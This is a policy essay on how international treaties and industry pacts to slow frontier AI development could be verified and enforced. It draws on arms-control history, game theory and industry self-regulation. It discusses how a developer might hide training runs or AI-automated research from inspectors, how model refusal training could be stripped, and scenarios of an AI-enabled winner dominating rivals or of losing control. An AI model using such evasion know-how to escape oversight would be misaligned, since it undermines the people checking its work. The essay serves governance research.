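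Separate devices look quicker. They don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could build them together and check each other's work. Harack and colleagues think this could take as little as several months of focused effort, though they expect preparing for full-scale checks to take at least a year and perhaps a few. The longer estimate seems safer for planning. A precise system might need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One device per rack of computers would be much cheaper but would make cheating easier.

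Little money was going into this work. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach to the hardware, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related work in 2025. In at least one useful trial, Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, to run confidential safety tests using security features in existing chips.

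### What rivals can see of each other

American companies could check on each other more easily than states could in one respect. The hardest case for inspectors is a government that can order chip designers, data-centre owners and AI developers to lie together, and OpenAI can't give Nvidia such an order. Companies could therefore rely more on security features and records from outside suppliers, although Google would be harder to check this way because it designs its own AI chips.

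Companies can also agree by contract to let auditors in, and the signatories of the White House Accord have already promised to hire some. Company staff know a lot and often change employers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret training run, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. Colleagues don't decide independently, since they may share loyalties and own shares in the same company, but involving hundreds of people in a secret would still be risky for a company.

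But no company has a right to enter a rival's site. If xAI refused to sign a pact, Anthropic could see only the models xAI released, and xAI could keep training a better one for its own use. The American companies also have no reliable way to see what DeepSeek or Moonshot is training, so a pact could give them good evidence about each other and still leave them knowing almost nothing about China.

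States can find out much more than companies can, using satellites, spies, customs records and a legal right to enter any company on their own territory. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates methods that a state can use without the other side's cooperation, such as satellites and spying, from those that need permission to enter or special rules for hardware.

A government's right to enter data centres ends at its own border. Harack and colleagues think even very capable intelligence agencies are unlikely to have reliable, continuous access to everything a rival's data centres compute. The United States may be able to find most large Chinese data centres on its own, but it would need China's cooperation to learn what their chips were doing.

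### Why a state might refuse inspectors

A state that is not cheating may still have good reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to attack the inspected state.

For an agreement to work, the inspecting state needs a high enough chance of detecting a breach, and the other state must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or building more weapons. Suppose the inspecting state insists on at least a 70% chance of detection. The two states can make a deal if the other state can safely open enough sites to provide an 80% chance, but not if it can safely provide only 50%.

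In Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could keep adding inspectors until cheating was too easy to catch. If each side could see enough by spying, they would not need inspectors.

Iraq shows what can happen when neither of these conditions holds. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted to search his palaces and interview staff from the office that concealed the weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. If China refused to open a data centre, the United States could easily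 make the same mistake.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They could not agree to limit air forces, because a factory making civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would discover how few military supplies it had. A data centre is nearly as conspicuous as a battleship, but switching it to forbidden work is even easier than switching an aircraft factory to bombers.

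### The missile treaty that solved the problem

The best-known success is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. These missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them.

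In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors study American stealth technology and other secrets.

In the second round, American negotiators asked for continuous access to only one missile factory. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but thought they would catch enough. Over the first three years, American inspectors made more than 400 visits and Soviet inspectors more than 230, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

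This fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well. The two sides went on arguing about inspections after they had settled how many missiles to destroy, which suggests that inspections were the obstacle. But the new design was only part of what changed. Soviet political leaders had also decided that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A clever sensor may not be enough if leaders still believe inspectors are a serious threat.

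The treaty also shows that detecting a breach does not resolve the dispute over it. In 2014, more than a decade after on-site inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of having a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it. Both sides raised their concerns at a first meeting but made no progress on them, and they met again in December 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

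### Whether AI sites resemble missile sites

Anthropic's researchers wrote in June 2026 that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Katzke and Futerman had argued that a superintelligence project would be incredibly hard to keep secret, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. Both claims can be true, because a developer could secretly train a model in a data centre that everyone knows about.

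If satellites have already found a building, its owner loses little by declaring it. This makes large commercial data centres easier to open to inspection than missile bases. Opening the computers inside is much more dangerous, because a spy could copy a model's weights and so obtain the model itself, while a spy who visited a missile factory still had to build the missile.

AI inspectors would therefore need something like the INF sensor, which checked one fact and revealed little else. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the rival states build and guard together. While a developer's chips are running, approved equipment computes a short code from the data. The developer later brings the data to the neutral centre, where inspectors use the code to confirm that nobody has altered it. They run their tests there, and only the results leave the building. The developer keeps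 its secrets, provided that neither state has secretly built in a way to copy the data. Harack and colleagues say that building such a centre securely still needs research.

Military AI would be harder to inspect. Armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all the chips are. Governments could keep these chips away from the sites where companies train large models, so that inspectors would have no reason to visit military bases. But someone would still have to confirm that the armed forces were not training a forbidden model themselves. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing chips in containers that inspectors can monitor without knowing their exact location, though this idea also needs more work. The first agreements might have to exclude some military computing, and each side would have to decide how much secret computing it could tolerate.

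### What counting chips can miss

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a limit on training computation as a stand-in because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to apply a better rule, which would require developers to show that a model was safe.

Chip counts become a worse measure of AI ability as training methods improve. Suppose a cheat has hidden 2% of the chips needed to train today's best model in a reasonable time. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, those chips will be enough to do so in about three and a half years. Inspectors who can tolerate missing that many chips now may not be able to then. Baker and colleagues conclude that no verification system of this kind can permanently keep a given ability out of everyone's reach. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced AI and give people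 time to prepare defences before dangerous abilities spread.

A developer might also divide a large training run among many small data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical, so their inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. Tracing chips from the factory would still help inspectors detect cheating that used many small collections of AI chips. But Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. If a developer used thousands of home computers, inspectors might have to depend on one of the many people involved to report it.

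Research done by AI systems may be the hardest of these problems. A company could stop training large models but use an existing one to find better training methods, and its chips would seem to be doing permitted work. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 total hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. But a system designed to detect thousands of chips running for months would not detect a project of this size.

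This was safety research, which most agreements would want to encourage. To tell it from forbidden research, inspectors would have to examine the models' instructions and outputs, as well as how much computation they used. Confidential tests could do some of this without exposing customers' data, but someone would first have to write down which research was forbidden.

Automated research would also weaken the methods that are ready today. If a secret project needed 20 people instead of 287, far fewer people could report it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report anyone who asks for them. A cheat could remove that training, but at least one person would have to do it, and that person might reveal it.

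## Whether a state's power to enforce makes up for its distrust

Catching a cheat does little good unless someone can stop the forbidden work or punish the cheat. Governments seem far better able to do this than companies, because they have regulators, courts and armies. But a government's courts have power only over people and companies under its control, and neither it nor anyone else can give orders to another government.

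### Who can compel whom

| What happens | Who can respond | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A company breaks its own country's law | Its government, through regulators, courts and police | The government may lack the expertise or the will |
| A company breaks a lawful contract with another company | A court, if the injured company sues | Damages may be small beside the value of winning the race |
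| A state breaks a treaty | Other states, through sanctions, sabotage or force | Punishment also hurts the states that impose it, and could start a war |

The US government showed its power over companies in 2026 when it held up two of Anthropic's models. It is harder for a government to know what to order. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, regulators largely rely on what developers tell them, because they lack the computing power and staff to test the most advanced models themselves. The European Union set aside €1 billion to carry out and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion in 2026 alone.

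Companies can also use the courts against each other. Suppose OpenAI and Google sign a lawful contract to admit the same auditor, and Google then shuts the auditor out. OpenAI can sue, and a judge can order Google to let the auditor back in or pay damages. But a court will not enforce a contract that breaks competition law, which a pact to pause might do. US courts also generally refuse to enforce a payment meant to punish a breach instead of compensating for it, so the companies could not write in a fine large enough to deter cheating. An American judgment would also have little effect on Chinese companies such as Moonshot or DeepSeek.

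Governments that sign a treaty have even less recourse if another signatory breaks it. The United States and China can each veto any action by the UN Security Council, so if either broke the treaty, the injured state would have to punish it directly, with whatever help its allies offered. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed relying on the threat of sabotage. Under their plan, called mutual assured AI malfunction, each state would refrain from building superintelligence because it expected its rivals to wreck the project by hacking, or with missiles if hacking wasn't enough.

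*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that such a standoff might gain time but could easily turn into a war. If cyber defences improved, missiles might become the only credible threat, and a government could fire them at a data centre that it wrongly believed was training a forbidden model. The standoff would also weaken as training methods improved, because developers would eventually no longer need large, easily targeted data centres.

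### When cheating pays

A party that is thinking of cheating has to weigh a penalty against a prize. It pays the penalty if the others catch it in time, meaning before it has gained a lead they cannot undo. Otherwise it wins the prize. Complying is the better choice if

(chance that the others catch it in time) × penalty > (chance that it escapes) × prize.

The chance of catching it therefore has to be greater than the prize divided by the sum of the prize and the penalty.

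| Prize | Penalty | The chance of catching a cheat must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 100 | 20 | 83% |
| 100 | 5 | 95% |

With a prize of 10 and a penalty of 5, inspectors need to catch more than two cheats in three to deter cheating. If the prize grows tenfold to 100 and the penalty only fourfold to 20, they need to catch more than five in six. This is the main difficulty with AI, since the prize may keep growing as the technology improves, while fines or sanctions stay the same size.

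The penalty also has to be believable. If the others are only 50% likely to impose a penalty of 20 on a cheat they catch, the expected penalty for a caught cheat is 10. With a prize of 100, the chance of catching the cheat then has to exceed 91% to deter cheating. A government can make a fine on one of its own companies nearly certain, but sanctions on a nuclear-armed trading partner are much less certain because every government that imposes them loses trade too.

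Timing matters just as much. In an earlier example, inspectors who re-ran 5% of a company's records each month had a 79% chance of catching a cheat within three months and a 95% chance within six. If the prize for winning were 100 and a cheat who was caught were certain to face a penalty of 20, those inspections would deter a cheat who needed six months to win but not one who needed three.

How much a government would gain by breaking the agreement depends on what it expects from superintelligence. If it expects to lose control of the technology, it has little to gain by building it first and might comply even if the penalty were small. But a government that expects to rule the world with superintelligence might not comply under any penalty that others could impose.

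### What states negotiate when they cannot enforce

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon works out how quickly each side must notice a breach for a deal to hold when there is no court and the only punishment is ending the deal. Suppose a deal brings two governments 5 a year each. A government that races in secret gets 20 a year until the other notices, after which both race openly and each loses 5 a year. If each values a gain a year from now at 60% of the same gain today, then by Fearon's formula a government gains by cheating only if the other needs more than a year to notice and respond. If secret racing brings 100 a year instead, the limit falls to about ten weeks.

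An uneven deal is harder to enforce. If one government gets only 2 a year from the agreement while secret racing still brings 20, it will be tempted to cheat whenever the other government needs more than about eight months to respond. A treaty that preserved America's lead might therefore need faster inspections in China than a treaty on equal terms.

All of this assumes that the injured side can still retaliate. Fearon notes in a footnote on civil wars that a faction that breaks a deal and seizes power may leave its opponents too weak to respond. People who expect AI to give its first owner a decisive advantage fear the same thing.

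Fearon also predicts that governments that expect to be unable to enforce any deal will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements, or not bargain at all. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors in, and John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, treated arms talks mainly as a contest for public opinion. When an American envoy promised that inspectors would not spy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev replied that nobody can stop a mouse from going for the cheese. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s over nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory and answer with tests of its own. Once the two governments could count missile launchers by satellite, they also negotiated limits on missiles.

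The US–China incident channel and dialogue of 2026 are what Fearon's theory would predict from governments that cannot yet verify compliance with a limit on AI. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements between the two countries politically untenable for now, partly because China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training methods. It thinks a lasting system of rules may come only after a crisis.

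But a state can also use difficulties with enforcement as an excuse to avoid an agreement. In a memo of June 1955, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Better inspections would not have changed his mind, because he expected a better deal later. An American official who thinks China will run short of chips could reason the same way. Chatham House says that Washington has no incentive to restrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home if it chooses.

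### Signals that cost something

A treaty needs less enforcement if each side believes that the other really wants it. Promises don't help, because a government that planned to cheat would make them too. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argued that states can reassure each other with costly signals, which are steps that a trustworthy state would take but an untrustworthy one would not. This works if the trustworthy state will risk more for cooperation than the untrustworthy one will.

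Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model in a laboratory. The model is a game with a trial round and a main round. In their version, trustworthy players have the payoffs of the assurance game, in the same proportions as before: 3 if both cooperate, 2 for exploiting the other, 1 if neither cooperates and 0 for being exploited. Untrustworthy players get 3 for exploiting the other and 2 if both cooperate. Neither player knows whether the other is trustworthy.

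Suppose each player thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is trustworthy, and the trial has the same stakes as the main round. An untrustworthy player who cooperates in the trial loses 1, whatever the other does. In return, it has a one in three chance of fooling a trustworthy partner and getting 3 instead of 1 in the main round, an average gain of two thirds. This is less than the 1 it loses, so it does better not to fake trustworthiness. If the trial's stakes were half as large, it would lose only 0.5 by faking, so it would fake.

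A trial with more than twice the stakes of the main round is also too large, because even a trustworthy player will not risk cooperating. To be convincing, the trial therefore has to have between two thirds and twice the stakes of the main round. If each player sees only a one in ten chance that the other is trustworthy, the range narrows to between 20% and 25% of the main round's stakes. Reassurance is still possible, but the two sides have to judge the stakes of the trial very precisely.

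Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly students, play the game. The players broadly followed the theory. When the trial was smallest, fewer than 60% of those who cooperated in it were trustworthy, compared with nearly 85% when it was largest. But in the games with the least initial trust, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the main round 60–80% of the time, even when the trial was a sensible size. The players knew the exact payoffs and odds, which governments never do. On the other hand, they could not talk to each other, and they were playing for about a dollar.

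Kydd applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, whom American leaders at first had little reason to trust. Gorbachev pulled Soviet troops out of Afghanistan and eastern Europe, which a leader planning to expand Soviet power would have been very reluctant to do.

Exchanging AI testing methods or opening a telephone line would be too easy to reassure anyone, and giving up the lead would be too dangerous. An intermediate step might work, such as sealing 5% of a country's largest AI clusters for six months and letting the other side's inspectors check the seals. A government that was racing to win would need those chips much more than one that wanted a slowdown. If the other government did the same, both could then seal a larger share.

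A law that made every American company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in its own research could be a signal too, if outsiders could confirm the wait. Washington could also relax its controls on chip exports, but China would then gain computing power before anyone knew whether it meant to slow down. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators regardless of what its rivals did is a similar signal from a company. Its value depends on whether the evaluators can see everything, since a company could move work it wanted to hide to another building.

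### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Two American industries tried to police themselves after disasters, and one did much better than the other.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led US plant operators to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute sends teams that include staff from other plants to inspect each site. According to a presentation on the website of the Washington think tank CSIS, the reviews are intrusive, the industry helps develop the standards but the institute has the final say, and the institute takes its demands directly to chief executives. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes an extraordinary transformation in how the industry managed safety.

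The institute had outside help. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, explains that US law in effect made the plants one another's insurers, so each could lose money through another's accident. Membership was voluntary in theory, but a plant outside the institute would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance. The institute could also turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The two still work together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

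The chemical industry had lost the public's confidence by the end of the 1980s. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 its trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care, with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. But each company set its own targets and reported on its own progress, and no outsider had to check the reports. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

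King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the plant with others of similar size making similar products. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of the programme. Members should therefore have found it easier to improve, but King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme sped up their progress. In Lenox's research, members improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

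Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three problems with such programmes. Bad performers join to improve their image, members promise more than they do, and companies that contribute nothing share in the industry's better reputation. All three could affect a pact among AI companies. Competition law also limited how far the chemical association could punish its members, and it would limit an AI pact in the same way.

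The White House Accord falls between the two cases. It requires outside auditors, which Responsible Care did not, but each AI company can set its own minimum standards and no one has announced a penalty for missing them. To be more like the nuclear institute, the accord would need a shared inspector that could report a company that fell short to a regulator with the power to stop its work.

Even then, the nuclear record may be too encouraging. Most US nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers to one another when a plant shut down. AI companies compete for the same customers and investors, so a company that reported a rival could gain from the rival's delay. That gives it a reason both to look for violations and to exaggerate them.

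### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, is the clearest warning for states. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty gave no one the right to inspect. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

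The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had existed.

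The compliance condition helps explain why cheating was attractive. If Soviet leaders saw only a 10% chance that anyone would prove a breach, the penalty had to be more than nine times the gain from cheating to deter them. They had little reason to expect a penalty that large.

The case also weakens the hope that large secret projects leak quickly. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and stayed secret for about 15 years. Its scientists could not easily leave the country or talk to a journalist, and Chinese researchers on a secret state project might be in a similar position.

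The United States had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969, but Moscow could not check that the work had stopped, and some Soviet officials apparently assumed that it had continued in secret. Giving up biological weapons was also a fairly small sacrifice for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, so even a trusting rival would have learned little from it.

The Soviet Union did not break every treaty it signed. In the late 1980s it destroyed its medium-range missiles while American inspectors watched. Nobody could check the ban on biological weapons in the same way, and the two treaties also differed in what a state could gain by cheating. The secret germ programme did not let Moscow defeat the United States, which still had its nuclear weapons. A secret lead in AI might be worth far more. Dasdan counts biological weapons among the successes of arms control, which seems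 generous. He still judges the conditions for an agreement on AI to be worse on most of the eight points he compares.

### The case for racing to win

People who want to win the race can accept everything above and still conclude that the more careful side should race, win, and spend its lead on making the technology safe. They can argue that a treaty nobody can enforce restrains only the governments that keep their word. Those governments would slow down while a dishonest one caught up in secret, leaving the least trustworthy government with the most powerful technology.

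Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% if the reckless side wins, 10% if the careful side wins and uses its lead well, and 5% if both slow down. If there is an even chance that the reckless side will secretly break a pact and win, signing carries a 22.5% risk of disaster, more than twice the 10% risk if the careful side races and wins. On these numbers, even someone who hates the race could choose it over a pact, which is safer only if the chance of such a breach is below about 14%.

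Two further claims support this view. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to make them safe, so slowing AI development could slow safety research too. And if AI begins to improve itself, a small lead could grow until rivals cannot catch up. A careful winner might then be able to stop for years, which no company or country could do in a close race without falling behind.

Winning is also official American policy. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 declares a race for "global dominance". The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by late August the administration had completed seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out another 54. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's fear that if America paused, its people could be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated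 A.I.", meaning AI under China's control.

### What the winner would win

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that powerful AI is coming soon and that a rival could use it to dominate others, but they still think racing is against a country's own interests. They start from the payoffs that advocates of racing assume and change them three times.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
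|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who want to race | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding what cooperation could achieve | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Besides the dangers that Katzke and Futerman had described, they warn that people could gradually hand so much control to AI that they could not take it back. Racing could also upset nuclear deterrence, for example if AI made it easier to find an enemy's submarines. Solving the technical problem of alignment would leave most of the dangers in place. Laws, treaties and public debate might reduce them, but a race leaves less time for those.

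Racing also weakens the safety research that is supposed to justify it. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, and such a test helps only if the developer is willing to stop when the model fails. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

Some doubt that a state's lead in AI would be large enough for it to dominate its rivals. An AI system might let its owner overpower a country with today's technology, but not a rival whose system is only slightly worse. A rival that was falling behind could also sabotage the leader's project or steal its model. AI companies were generally at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only level five would stop the best-resourced state hackers.

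Arbel and Tokson go further and argue that the AI race has no finish line. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but a country that gets ahead in AI has to keep working to stay ahead. Competitors can also learn from the leader's advances. OpenAI revealed little about how o1, its first "reasoning" model, worked when it released the model in September 2024. But competitors learned that the approach could succeed, and four months later DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. Arbel and Tokson argue that to win permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into lasting submission. If leaders mean this by winning, Arbel and Tokson want them to tell voters openly.

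These objections can reverse the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose the careful side has only a 70% chance of winning, and its lead has shrunk so much that the risk of disaster after it wins is 25% instead of 10%. Racing then carries a 29.5% risk of disaster, higher than the 22.5% risk from a pact with an even chance of failing.

In the payoff table, holding back is the better choice only in the fourth row, and only if a country thinks its rival is more than one third likely to hold back too. In the third row, the country still does at least as well by racing, whatever its rival does. The fourth row assumes cooperation that both sides can verify and enforce, which is what people who want to race doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that readers should not put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, but how much trust a country needs depends on how large the numbers are.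 If holding back while the rival races is worth −7 instead of 0, the country has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will hold back.

### The racers' reply

A supporter of racing can answer that leaks are a reason to guard models better, not to give up the lead. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. AI depends on those chips, so America and its allies may be able to hold back a rival even if it has copied every idea.

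The best argument for racing is that self-improving AI could give the winner a lasting lead. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge this possibility, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. By late 2026 AI was already helping to build its successors, and nobody knew how far this would go. Even a two-year lead could be long enough for the winner to impose its terms.

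The racers can also point out that their critics Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do in the hardest case, when its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They also wrote in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment and the free movement of researchers between companies and countries. That point is weaker now, after a year in which both governments treated AI as a matter of national power.

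But the racers' plan has its own enforcement problem, because it works only if the winner pauses to make its technology safe, and nobody could force it to. In the role-playing games, no team that was about to deploy transformative AI delayed because of an imminent safety concern. When Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI more widely, he said "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A government that believes this is unlikely to spend a lead of seven to nine months on safety.
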